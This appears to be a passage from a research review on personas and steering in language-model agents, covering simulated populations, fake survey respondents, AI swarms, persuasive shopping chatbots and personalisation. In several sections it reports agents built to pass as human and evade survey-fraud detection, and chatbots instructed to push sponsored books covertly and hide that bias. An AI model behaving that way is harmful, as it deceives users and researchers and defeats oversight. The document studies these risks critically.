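Fan and colleagues tested whether a researcher can adjust the traits of such agents finely enough for an experiment. Forty agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B, chose between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of winning n tokens or nothing. The researchers raised n from 10 to 180 in steps of five. The gamble is worth n/2 on average, so an agent indifferent to risk would switch to it at n = 100. Unsteered agents switched at about 125, which means they were somewhat cautious, as people tend to be.

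This was difficult to change with a persona prompt. Describing the agents as "barely" risky had no effect. Describing them as "slightly" risky made them give up a certain 50 tokens for a gamble once the prize reached 20 to 25 tokens. That gamble is worth 10 to 12.5 tokens on average, so no one with a slight taste for risk would take it.

The researchers then strengthened two sparse autoencoder features labeled as related to risk-taking. At a moderate setting, the agents began switching to the gamble at about 75 tokens, and the share choosing it rose gradually from there. At a stronger setting, they switched at 65 to 70 tokens.

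Fan and colleagues got even finer control with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's activations whether an agent will take the gamble. The probe's weights form a direction that researchers can add to the activations like a persona vector. By searching for the right steering strength, the team could set the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2.

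The comparison with prompts was uneven, however, because the researchers tuned the probe to hit numerical targets but did not let prompts mention payoffs or thresholds. That restriction was reasonable, since an agent told to switch at 75 tokens is no longer simulating anything. The probe was also trained on choices in the same lottery, so it may have found a direction for "choose the second option" rather than a general appetite for risk. Fan and colleagues showed that a creativity probe trained on uses for a brick also worked for staplers, paperclips and bowls. A risk probe would need a similar test on other decisions, such as those about insurance or investments.

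In the unsteered and feature-steered groups, the forty agents' prompts differed only by an identification number, so any disagreement among the agents came from the randomness with which a model picks its words. The experiment is therefore closer to asking one person the same question forty times than to asking forty people.

More elaborate prompts did not help with risk. Fan and colleagues showed the agents six worked examples with reasoning, and varied the share of examples that ended in the gamble from none to all. The switching point stayed between 97 and 101 tokens whatever the share. Perhaps the examples led the model to calculate the average payoff, which makes 100 the natural place to switch. When asked to reason step by step without examples, the agents were more cautious and switched at about 140 tokens.

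### The ultimatum game

Better prompting did work in the ultimatum game, another standard experiment in economics. A proposer receives 100 tokens and offers some of them to the agent. If the agent accepts, they split the tokens as proposed, and if it refuses, both get nothing. Unsteered agents began to accept when the offer exceeded about 30 tokens, and agents with an altruistic persona accepted as little as 10. Worked examples with reasoning could move the threshold gradually between about 10 and 40, depending on how many of the examples ended in acceptance. The probe moved it between 30 and 60.

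This game is a doubtful measure of altruism, although the study assumes it is one. An agent that cares only about its own tokens should also accept an offer of 10, because 10 is better than nothing. People who refuse low offers usually do so because they would rather lose a little than accept unfair treatment. A low threshold for accepting offers could therefore reflect generosity, greed or indifference to fairness. The researchers controlled the agents' behaviour well but did not establish which trait they were controlling.

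On two creative tasks, the best prompts raised scores more than strengthening features did. Five language models scored the answers from 1 to 10. For uses of a brick, strengthening three creativity features lowered the average score by 0.23, while asking the model to reason before answering raised it by 1.52. For improvements to a stapler, strengthening the features added 0.45 points, while a creative persona combined with reasoning added 0.59. In this study, strengthening features clearly outperformed good prompts only on the lottery.

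### Choosing a strength for each role

A simulated society needs many different characters, and a steering strength that works for one may not work for another. In *Role Steering of Language Models for Social Simulations*, Song, Parwani and colleagues (2026) built a separate steering direction for each of 275 roles in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. They tested each direction at four strengths on 228 questions that did not depend on the role, and used GPT-4.1-mini to rate how well the answers fitted the role's profile.

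The role directions scored 63.2 on average. For comparison, the researchers steered along a general direction associated with the model's default assistant persona, which scored 41.1 and made the vocabulary much less varied at higher strengths. Most roles improved as the strength rose, but 38 of them, about one in seven, got worse on all six measures. Applying one high strength to the whole population would damage those agents, and the average score could hide the damage. Song and colleagues recommend testing every role and choosing its strength individually before the simulation starts.

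GPT-4.1-mini also generated the reference answers for each role when prompted to play it. A high score therefore shows that a steered agent resembles another model's portrayal of the role, which may differ from how people in that role behave.

### Simulated users

Companies that build customer-service bots and other assistants often test them on user simulators, which are models that play the customer. Because developers train chatbots to be helpful, a simulated customer tends to stay cooperative until the task is done, even when a real one would have lost patience and left. The bot being tested then gets credit for successes it would not have had with real customers. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this known fault in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*.

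To counter this, the researchers built a "user role vector", mainly for Qwen 3.5 9B. The model read 720 real conversations between people and chatbots and wrote two reflections on each, one from the user's point of view and one from the assistant's. The researchers calculated the vector from these reflections using the same method as for a persona vector, with the user's role in place of a trait. Adding the vector made the model's requests shorter and more casual. When asked to write a request for help with flat-pack furniture, the unsteered model produced a long sentence about manuals, parts and tools, while the steered model opened with "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture."

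The researchers then tested whether the simulator would give up as people do. They used 735 real conversations, each of which ended after eight exchanges, and had it predict after every exchange whether the user would leave. Steering raised the share of conversations in which it predicted a departure from 48 to 67 per cent. But with this steering, it predicted the correct moment in only 4.4 per cent of conversations, the same as without steering. Since every real user stayed for eight exchanges, almost all the extra departures came too early.

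In a second test, the model played a student struggling with mathematics, and the researchers compared its messages with those of real students.

| Share of messages showing | Real students | Unsteered model | Strongly steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| A clarification question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

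Jeong and colleagues report that steering exaggerated the behaviours the model had been told to show, by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real students. This is roughly the average gap between the last column and the first. The unsteered model already exceeded real students by about 7 points on the same measure, so steering did not cause the whole gap. Half of the 17.9 points come from clarification questions, which the model, steered or not, asked about twice as often as real students did. Steering pushed doubt and mistakes far past the human level but brought misunderstanding much closer to it.

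Steering also blurred the differences between individuals. When the prompt included a profile of how a particular student wrote, strong steering lowered the simulator's similarity to that student from 3.49 to 3.20 on a five-point scale. A judge model compared conversations at four steering strengths and most often ranked the strongest last for expressing the student's own traits. One would expect this, because a single vector averaged over hundreds of conversations moves every simulated user in the same direction.

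A written profile was more effective than the vector. Adding a profile to a prompt that asked for reasoning raised similarity from 2.57 to 3.43, while steering without a profile raised it from 2.61 to 2.73. The vector may be more useful for monitoring. Without steering, simulators whose activations lay further in the user's direction resembled real users more closely (a correlation of 0.43, or 0.31 after controlling for message length). This activation measure fell as conversations went on, so a company could use it to detect when a simulated customer is starting to write like an assistant again.

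### Control without validity

An agent can respond exactly as intended to steering and still behave unlike the people it represents. *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2026) uses the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to share with another. Ma extracted directions from the model that correspond to changes in the prompt, such as making a persona female instead of male, and used them to alter how those details affected the model's decisions. A researcher with this control could make female agents more or less generous than male ones, but neither result would be evidence about women and men. Ma therefore draws conclusions only about the model's internal workings and says that any claim about people needs a separate comparison with human behaviour.

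Comparisons of that kind have found recurring faults. Ma describes two, drawing on work by Wang and colleagues. In misportrayal, the model plays a member of a group as outsiders imagine that group, rather than as its members describe themselves. In flattening, it gives the most typical answer every time, erasing the differences within the group. A government or company that relied on such agents could believe it had consulted a minority when it had only collected stereotypes.

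Flattening also distorts statistics. The review *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that simulated answers can vary less than human ones. It concludes that they may help to weed out badly written questions but can't replace people for estimating how common a condition is or setting the cut-off for a diagnosis. Simulated populations can also exaggerate the connections between traits, according to research cited in *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026). An analyst could then find a strong link between, say, age and distrust of banks when the link is weak in real people.

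Some of the distortion arises before any agent answers a question, because researchers often have a model write the agents' profiles. Li, Chen and colleagues compared personas at four levels of detail. The simplest had only an age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data. For the second level, a model added facts such as income and occupation from fixed categories, and for the third it added opinions and pastimes. For the most detailed level, it wrote a free-form biography. The team generated about a million personas with six open models and had them vote in simulated American elections.

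The census personas came closest to the real result of the 2024 presidential election. The more of the profile a model had written, the further left the simulated vote moved. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the free-form biographies and cast the votes, the Democrats won every state. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also shifted left, although those results were presumably in the models' training data.

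The drift also appeared outside politics. Personas with more model-written detail were more likely to choose an expensive green car over a cheaper, less green one, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li, Chen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with these, so they can't say which level of detail was most accurate. They found that the profiles became more positive in tone as the model wrote more of their content. A carmaker or film studio testing products on such personas could easily mistake the model's bias for public preference.

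### Profiles based on human data

If the drift comes from letting a model invent profiles freely, one remedy is to base them on real people. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) had a model summarise what individual authors had posted on Reddit, Twitter and blogs. They discarded poor summaries, which left more than 160,000 personas. They then had a model answer a Big Five questionnaire as each persona and compared the answers with those of a million people.

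The comparison gives each persona a weight equal to how common answers like its own are among people, divided by how common they are among the personas. If 10 per cent of people but 2 per cent of personas answer a certain way, each of those personas gets a weight of 5. The researchers kept the 70 per cent of personas with the highest weights. They then drew a final set from these, favouring personas whose answers were closest to the human answers they were matched with.

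The selected set matched human answers better than six public collections of personas, all of which differed substantially from the human pattern. But most of the tests were questionnaires, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that a model's Big Five scores barely predict how it behaves in tasks. A simulated population can therefore match the human distribution of personality scores without making the decisions people would make.

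Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, found little benefit in building personas from behavioural records. They built personas from film reviews, shopping histories and answers to other surveys, and used them to predict how demographic groups would respond to five surveys. One of their measures was the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated results to match the real ones. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, this share was 16.9 per cent for personas built from film reviews, the same as for agents given no information about the group. Agents given a single fact, such as the group's sex or age range, did better, at 15.1 per cent. Personas built from other sources beat all the simple baselines only on the last two surveys, and by small margins.

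The main problem was putting personas in the wrong group. The model had to infer a reviewer's age, income or politics from the reviews, and was often wrong. When Lee and colleagues used the reviewers' true demographic details, the predictions improved substantially. Personas built from people's answers to one part of a survey worked best for predicting their other answers, especially for small groups. That approach requires surveying real people first, so it can extend a survey but can't replace it.

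Ye and colleagues tried to choose the contents of a profile more carefully, using more than 11,000 published studies of people. For a given question, their system finds relevant studies, works out which traits predict the answer, and gives each simulated person a plausible combination of those traits. A whole population costs less than 50 cents. The method did well on belief in misinformation and on attitudes to AI tools, but gave mixed results on income redistribution. It also reintroduces some of the guesswork it was designed to remove, because the system uses only titles and abstracts, which rarely give full statistics, and a language model fills in the missing ones.

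### Simulated patients

Some uses don't require a simulated population to match the proportions of a real one. Stanford HAI's *Today's AI Talks Like “Nobody.” New Research Gives It Real Personality* describes PsychAdapter, a small addition to an open-weight model that takes numerical scores for age, Big Five traits, depression and life satisfaction. Its developers trained it on about 500,000 tweets and 700,000 blog posts that other software had scored for these traits. A user can request text in the style of, for example, a young person with high extraversion and severe depression.

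The developers suggest using it to simulate patients with specific symptoms, so that crisis-line workers and clinicians can practise without involving real patients. Trainees need a wide range of believable callers, and it matters little if some types appear more often than they would in life. Stereotyping is a more serious problem, because a trainee who has only met callers who sound obviously depressed may miss one who doesn't. Expert raters found that the text fitted the intended personality with 87 per cent accuracy and the intended mental state with 97 per cent, but these ratings don't measure whether practice with simulated patients helps trainees handle real calls.

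### Rehearsing persuasion

Johannes Eichstaedt, one of PsychAdapter's developers, warned that the tool could serve "micro-targeting and influence operations", and said anyone who generates text for a particular psychological profile should label it as AI-generated. The developers also propose "digital cohorts", groups of simulated people on whom social scientists could test a programme before offering it to the public. A political campaign or a fraudster could also use a cohort, trying hundreds of messages on anxious or lonely personas and sending real people only the ones that worked.

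Stanford HAI warns of this danger but reports no case of it. The rehearsal would also have the same flaws as honest research with simulated populations. A campaign that tested its messages on the most detailed personas in the study by Li, Chen and colleagues would be preparing for an electorate in which every state votes Democratic. More accurate personas would remove this obstacle for both researchers and manipulators.

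### Fake survey respondents

Companies pay people to answer surveys online, which gives cheats a reason to have a model answer instead. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025, PNAS) showed that this is technically possible. Westwood's program gives each fake respondent an age, sex, race, education, income, home state and political party, drawn at random in realistic proportions. A prompt of about 500 words tells the model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to answer as that person. The program keeps a record of earlier answers, moves the mouse as a person would, and makes occasional typing mistakes.

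The fake respondents passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 standard attention checks. The instructions for one question were that humans should type 17 and language models should type the first digits of pi, and the fake respondents always typed 17. Their answers also suited their personas. Those with a postgraduate degree named 95.5 per cent of American state capitals correctly, compared with 30.0 per cent for those who had not finished high school. Westwood also found that an added instruction could make the fake respondents skew a poll. All of this requires only prompting, so anyone with access to a commercial model could attempt it.

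*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, PNAS, October 2026) measured how often such fraud happens, which the experiment did not do. The researchers tried twelve detection tests on various AI agents and on 211 people who took them in person, and kept the five that caught many agents but almost no people. The most effective looked for typing that was too fast, too even or otherwise unlike a person's. Others hid instructions in transparent text that only an agent would read.

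Only 2.4 per cent of the people tested in person failed any of the five tests. On seven online platforms, the rate ranged from 6.0 per cent on Prolific to 41.0 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the other five were between 8.6 and 19.6 per cent. These rates only approximate the share of AI agents, since people who look up answers or paste in text can also fail. Agents that passed the tests would not be counted, though Zhang and colleagues think there were few. Commercial agents that used an improved version of Westwood's prompt and worked without human help failed every time.

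One expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that avoided detection, though it was not designed to get past one of the five tests. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That would deter someone who wants to earn money from surveys, but it would be less of a deterrent to someone who wants to distort a poll, because a thousand completed surveys would cost about $6,000. The sign-up checks on the better platforms, which make it hard to open many accounts, probably protect better against that kind of attack.

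Suspect answers changed a result in the study. When asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, Mechanical Turk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Other researchers think the alarm is exaggerated. In April 2026, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported on a study funded by Prolific. The study flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, and around 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate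 the threat and confuse separate risks. One of them works for Prolific and another has advised it. Zhang and colleagues' work is more persuasive because they published their data and materials. It supports a middle position, in which the risk depends heavily on the platform.

Much of the bad data in online research comes from people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a global trade in survey accounts, and responses that looked automated but came from people who spoke little English. Real participants also use chatbots to help with their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 45 per cent of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Tests designed to catch fully automated agents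 may miss a person who uses a chatbot to improve an answer.

### Coordinated false personas

Besides deceiving researchers as fake survey respondents, false personas could deceive the public directly on social media. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of large groups of AI agents that pose as ordinary users and work together. Older propaganda bots mostly posted copies of the same message, which made them easy to spot. Agents with separate personas could each write in their own style, adapt to the people around them and join different communities while promoting the same view.

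Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* identifies the main danger as "synthetic consensus", the false impression that many independent people agree. Asch's experiments showed how strongly an apparent majority can influence people, so an AI swarm that could make an opinion look normal would not need convincing arguments.

The article in *Science* is largely a forecast. Westwood's respondents show that a model can hold a believable persona through a survey, but not that thousands of such personas could stay coordinated for months, escape a platform's defences and change what people believe. The safeguards under discussion include looking for agreement that is statistically unlikely among independent users and reducing the rewards for fake engagement. The first method doesn't require telling any single persona apart from a person. But it could also flag genuine campaigns,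 whose members coordinate openly and often repeat the same message, so a platform would need other evidence before removing anyone.

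## Recommendation and shopping assistants

A shopping assistant only has to pass for one impartial adviser, unlike a swarm of false personas, which has to pass for many independent people. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites an industry estimate that 30 to 45 per cent of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products. AI companies and retailers are adding sponsored content to these conversations.

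Recommendation assistants can use personas in several ways, which affect the customer differently. Suppose a reader asks a bookshop's chatbot for a holiday novel. If the chatbot infers the reader's personality from past purchases, it may offer an experimental novel to someone it judges high in openness and a familiar detective story to someone it judges anxious. If the shop gives the chatbot itself a personality, it may recommend the same book in a warmer, drier or pushier tone. The shop can also test several versions of the chatbot on simulated readers and install the one whose suggestions they accept most often, which affects the real reader only on the next visit.

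### A chatbot with sponsored books

Salvi and colleagues tested the effects of a shop instructing its chatbot to act as a salesperson. The instructions made a helpful-sounding adviser serve the shop's interests as well as the customer's, though they named no psychological trait. Most of the customers did not know that the chatbot was also serving the shop.

In January and February 2026, the researchers recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read ebooks. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and expected to receive it. The software treated a randomly chosen fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. A reader unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

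Five groups of about 400 people took part. One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot that ran on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235B or DeepSeek v3.2. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received five books, one of them sponsored. For one group, it showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. For the other three, it was instructed to steer people towards the sponsored book. One of these three groups also saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and for another, the chatbot was also instructed to hide the steering.

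| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot with orders to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

For the detection score, participants said whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. The score is the average share of the named books that were sponsored, counting participants who noticed no favouritism as zero.

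Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The five models did not differ significantly. Persuasion was less effective when the model was told to hide it, but the share was still about 14 percentage points higher than with the neutral chatbot. Only 14.6 per cent of people reported any bias when the model was told to hide its persuasion, compared with 22.3 per cent when it persuaded without that instruction.

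The labels did not significantly reduce persuasion, but this finding is less secure than the others. The researchers chose the group size to detect differences of about 10 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They also ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, as part of a second study. Even so, the labels can't have removed most of the effect, because 55.5 per cent is still far above the 26.8 per cent for the neutral chatbot.

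The transcripts help explain why. Three language models coded the tactics in each book description, and their coding closely matched that of two researchers. The persuading chatbots used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the rest, and wrote 67 more words about them. They attached caveats and warnings to the other books 55 percentage points more often. Demonstrably false praise was rare. Conversations in which the chatbot talked down the alternatives were the most likely to end in a sponsored choice, but this is only a correlation because the models picked their own tactics. A "Sponsored" label marks the book the chatbot is praising but doesn't warn the reader that the chatbot is being unfair to the other four.

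After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30.3 and 38.7 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points with the search page. In the persuasion groups, the number of people keeping their book therefore fell by roughly a seventh.

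About two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so Salvi and colleagues' conclusion that the chatbots created genuine conviction seems too strong. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so people had no reason to like them less. Still, people who had been steered were about as content as everyone else, so a shop or regulator that looked only for dissatisfied customers might see nothing wrong.

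Persuasion was probably easier in this setting than in a real shop, because participants spent none of their own money and the researchers asked them not to look the books up elsewhere, which removed a shopper's most obvious defence. But a real advertiser would promote books to the people most likely to want them, which could make persuasion more effective. The experiment covered only one session and one cheap product.

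### Matching the pitch to the customer

The persuading chatbots often linked a sponsored book to tastes the reader had mentioned. A seller could go further and fit the argument to the reader's personality. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on Conversational Recommender Systems*, using simulated customers, mostly in conversations about films. They gave each customer a high or low level of every Big Five trait. A second model had to sell the customer a particular film without being told these traits.

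The selling model could use six strategies: checkable facts, expert authority, the film's popularity, an appeal to emotion, a link to the customer's tastes, or a reasoned explanation. Agreeable customers accepted suggestions soonest, extraverted customers accepted them more often, and neurotic customers were harder to persuade. The selling model appealed to emotion most often with all personality types, and used facts and reasoning less, except with conscientious customers. It cited popularity more with extraverts.

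Much of this follows from the prompt, which described agreeable customers as "cooperative and trusting" and those high in openness as "receptive to new content". Zhao and colleagues also call the emotional appeal the most effective strategy because the seller used it most, but frequency doesn't measure success. In their example, the seller promotes the film *New Shaolin Temple* to a customer who isn't keen on action films. The customer agrees to consider it after hearing that it has elements of drama. The reply that the researchers count as an emotional appeal, "Great! I'm sure you'll like it", comes only after the customer has agreed.

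A fair test would assign strategies at random and count acceptances, preferably among real customers because simulated ones have known faults. The example still shows how a fixed sales target distorts personalisation. The seller used the customer's taste for drama to defend a film it had already chosen, instead of looking for a better one.

Personality matching could also treat groups of customers unequally. *PerFairX* (Sah, 2025) used two kinds of prompt to ask ChatGPT and DeepSeek for fifteen films or pieces of music. The neutral prompt requested popular titles for a general audience, while the other described a personality, such as "an introverted movie lover who prefers thoughtful, emotional stories". Sah inferred each user's Big Five traits from the genres in their viewing or listening history, then measured how well the recommendations fitted those traits and how much they differed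 between demographic groups.

| Films | Fit to personality, neutral prompt | Fit, personality prompt | Gap between groups, neutral prompt | Gap, personality prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.749 | 0.739 | 0.679 | 0.825 |
| DeepSeek | 0.280 | 0.848 | 0.237 | 0.726 |

The gap is the difference between two groups' chances of getting a recommendation, so 0 means equal treatment. It widened for both models with the personality prompt, and the results for music were similar. The prompt made DeepSeek's recommendations fit personality much better, but not ChatGPT's, so ChatGPT's users would have had more inequality without a better match.

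In principle, if a system links introversion with romantic dramas, and its personality estimates differ between women and men, the two groups will see different films even when nobody mentions gender. But Sah used only five user profiles for films and five for music, far too few to separate a group's treatment from one person's tastes. The neutral prompt was also the same for everyone, which makes the large gaps it produced hard to explain. An unequal result isn't always unfair, since groups may differ in what they enjoy. To test whether it is unfair, a researcher would need to compare people from different groups who have the same tastes.

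### Preferences as steering vectors

Most of these systems adapt to a customer through the prompt. Activation steering can also do this, using a vector for a preference instead of a trait. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) built vectors for five preferences, including one that runs from budget to luxury. Each vector consisted of a probe's weights, as did the one that adjusted agents' appetite for risk in the lottery experiment. When asked where to eat, a chatbot steered towards luxury suggests Michelin-starred restaurants, while one steered towards budget suggests casual chains.

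The researchers then gave users three ways to control the steering strength. The first was a slider that they could set from −100 to 100 at any time. The second was a calibration step before the conversation, which showed them pairs of answers and moved the strength towards the ones they preferred. The third adjusted the strength automatically based on what users said and displayed its current estimate as a percentage. For example, a complaint about expensive gifts moved the setting towards budget options. Fourteen people tried all three, plus a chatbot that they could influence only by typing, on tasks such as choosing gifts and restaurants.

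With calibration, the chatbot's suggestions correlated at 0.59 with the preferences people had stated beforehand, compared with 0.46 for the slider, 0.26 for background learning and 0.11 for typing alone. These figures may understate how much typing helps. In the calibrated version, the steering strength was almost unrelated to what the chatbot suggested (0.04), apparently because people typed corrections when the calibration was wrong. One participant whose setting was far towards budget kept asking for "reputable or designer options". Bo and colleagues also acknowledge that their typing-only chatbot was a weak comparison, since it didn't help users describe what they wanted.

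Participants disagreed about how much control they wanted. Six said they would be most likely to use the slider again, five chose the background learning and three chose the calibration. Those who favored the slider liked deciding for themselves, while others preferred just to talk. Some participants disliked having the chatbot draw conclusions about them, and one said the displayed percentage "felt judgy". Average ratings for satisfaction and sense of control did not differ significantly between the four versions.

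A written profile of a person's tastes is easier to understand than a number. In Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues' *SteerEval* (2026), a model summarises a person's film history in a paragraph, which the person can then edit. *SteerEval* simulated edits asking for more or less of 94 topics, from genres to distressing content such as a dog's death. Edits asking for less of a topic shifted the rankings in the right direction for 76 of the 94, but the effects were small. The chance that a film with the unwanted topic ranked above one without it fell by 2.7 percentage points on average, and by only 0.1 points for films in which a dog dies.

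The main cause was that the model often lacked information about what a film contained. When Zhou and colleagues added that information to each film's description, the average drop grew to 16.8 points. A different method, which ranked films by how similar their descriptions were to the profile, moved films with the unwanted topic up the list. This apparently happened because any mention of a topic, even a negative one, made the two texts more alike. A control that users can read can therefore do very little, or even the opposite of what the user intended.

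*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that offers help without being asked, such as reminders, and keeps personal settings on the user's own device. For each of five kinds of preference, such as timing, tone and how much the assistant may do without permission, the device stores a vector and a strength. When the user rejects a suggestion, ignores it or gives it a low rating, the software calculates the difference between the activations for the unwanted response and those for the user's written comment on what would have been better. The vector is the running average of these differences. Repeated complaints raise the strength up to a limit, and it fades when no new feedback supports it. In a bookshop's assistant, this fading would stop a single present bought for a child from influencing recommendations for years.

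This arrangement protects privacy, since the feedback doesn't have to leave the device, but the evidence that it improves the assistant is thin. In simulated tests on unfamiliar activities, the steered assistant did not do significantly better than the same model without personal vectors. In a study of 34 people, participants preferred personalised responses to ordinary ones in 62 per cent of comparisons, but the personalised responses had been fitted to invented personas. In a second test, the assistant adapted to the participants themselves, and they rated it higher than a fixed version. Xuan and colleagues treat that result as descriptive because the groups were small.

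A company can also build the vectors without asking the user for anything. *Fleet Pilot* (2026), by Du, Liu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, describes a system that runs a past request and its recorded answer through the model twice, once with related records from the same user and once with records from other people. The difference in activations becomes a vector for that request. When a new request arrives, the system finds the most similar old ones and adds the average of their vectors. On a test of choosing the right web function for a user's request, this raised accuracy to 85.7 per cent, compared with 84.2 per cent for the best result from putting past examples in the prompt. Du and colleagues note that the vectors may also reflect differences in topic or length, not only what the user wants.

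### When the seller sets the direction

| Control | Who sets it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | The user | The current setting |
| Background learning | The system, from the user's messages | A percentage |
| Written film profile | The system, then the user by editing | The full text |
| Vectors on the device | The system, from the user's feedback | Changes in the assistant's behaviour |
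| Vectors from company logs | The company, from past activity | Changes in the assistant's behaviour |
| Chatbot with sponsored books | The seller | Nothing, or a label |

The steering systems in this table are all meant to serve the user, but the method would work equally well for a seller. A shop could add the luxury vector for every customer, or only for those it expects to pay more. Customers might then find it hard to get cheaper recommendations by asking for them. Bo and colleagues tested whether stating a preference in the request changed the answers of steered models. Stating a preference about cost had a significant effect in only one of the five models, Gemma 2 9B, so they chose it for their user study. The test used thirty requests and small models, so it may have missed weaker effects in the other four. None of these studies has tested a vector chosen by a seller.

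A seller doesn't need a steering vector, since Salvi and colleagues got their results with instructions alone, but a vector would be easier to hide. Salvi and colleagues suggest that independent auditors examine the chatbots' system prompts and behaviour, and that companies separate recommendation from commercial aims. If the seller used a vector, auditors could detect it only through the chatbot's behaviour.

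Visible controls don't stop a shopping chatbot from favouring the seller either. A customer who moves a slider to "budget" controls the price range, but the shop can still favour its own brand among the cheap products. The slider may even make the customer trust the chatbot more. A better check is to give the chatbot the same request many times while changing which product is sponsored. If its descriptions change with the sponsorship, they serve the seller's interests, however the seller steered the chatbot. Consumer law may forbid some of this, but enforcing it would still require evidence from tests like these.

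### Slow influence

The best evidence on small daily nudges from an assistant over months, which many people worry about more than a single sales pitch, comes from politics and is fairly reassuring. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single, openly persuasive conversation.

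Hiding the persuasion also weakened it in the book experiment, but by much less than in the political one. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the persuading chatbot raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points, and the one told to hide its persuasion raised it by 14. Covert persuasion therefore kept about 40 per cent of the effect, compared with about 5 per cent in the political experiment. The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured different things.

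There are good reasons to expect shopping to differ from the political experiment, where people already had a view and the chatbot had to argue them out of it. Someone who asks for a holiday novel usually has no opinion about the five books on offer, and may be happy with any of them. The shopper has also asked for advice and is about to act on it, whereas a political topic may seldom come up in everyday use. A shopping assistant chooses what to show and how to describe it, so it can change what customers buy without changing any belief they would recognise as their own.

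Commercial influence also doesn't have to build up over time to be worth paying for, because a chatbot that shifts 14 in every 100 purchases earns money for its sponsor even if each customer forgets the conversation the same evening. Over several months, the effect could grow as customers come to trust the assistant, or shrink as disappointing purchases and news reports make them suspicious. Fewer people kept their books after learning about the sponsorship, which suggests that some customers would react badly to finding out. Testing how the effect changes over time would take an experiment that lasts as long as the political one and where people spend their own money and can shop elsewhere.

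## Social robots

Social robots are designed to interact with people. Unlike a shopping chatbot, which has only words, they also have a voice and usually a face, and some can gesture or move around a room. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Atuhurra, 2024) reviews more than 250 papers and describes social robots that teach languages, wait tables and help people with dementia. A language model supplies a robot's words, so expressing a persona through the rest of the robot's body requires additional software.

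### From an interview to a face

Designers often start from a list of trait settings. *Robot Character Generation and Adaptive Human-Robot Interaction with Personality Shaping* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that sets each Big Five trait to a level such as high, medium or low. The language model uses these settings to choose the robot's emotion and action. In the three robots described next, the language model writes the words, and separate software controls the face or the movements.

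*PACE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the designer's list with an interview. Ameca, a humanoid robot with a very expressive face, asks the user five questions, such as what they are proud of, whether they jump at an unpredictable opportunity or look for hidden risks, and what behaviour they can't tolerate in a teammate. If an answer is too brief, the language model adds a follow-up question, which happened about once per person. The interview takes four and a half minutes.

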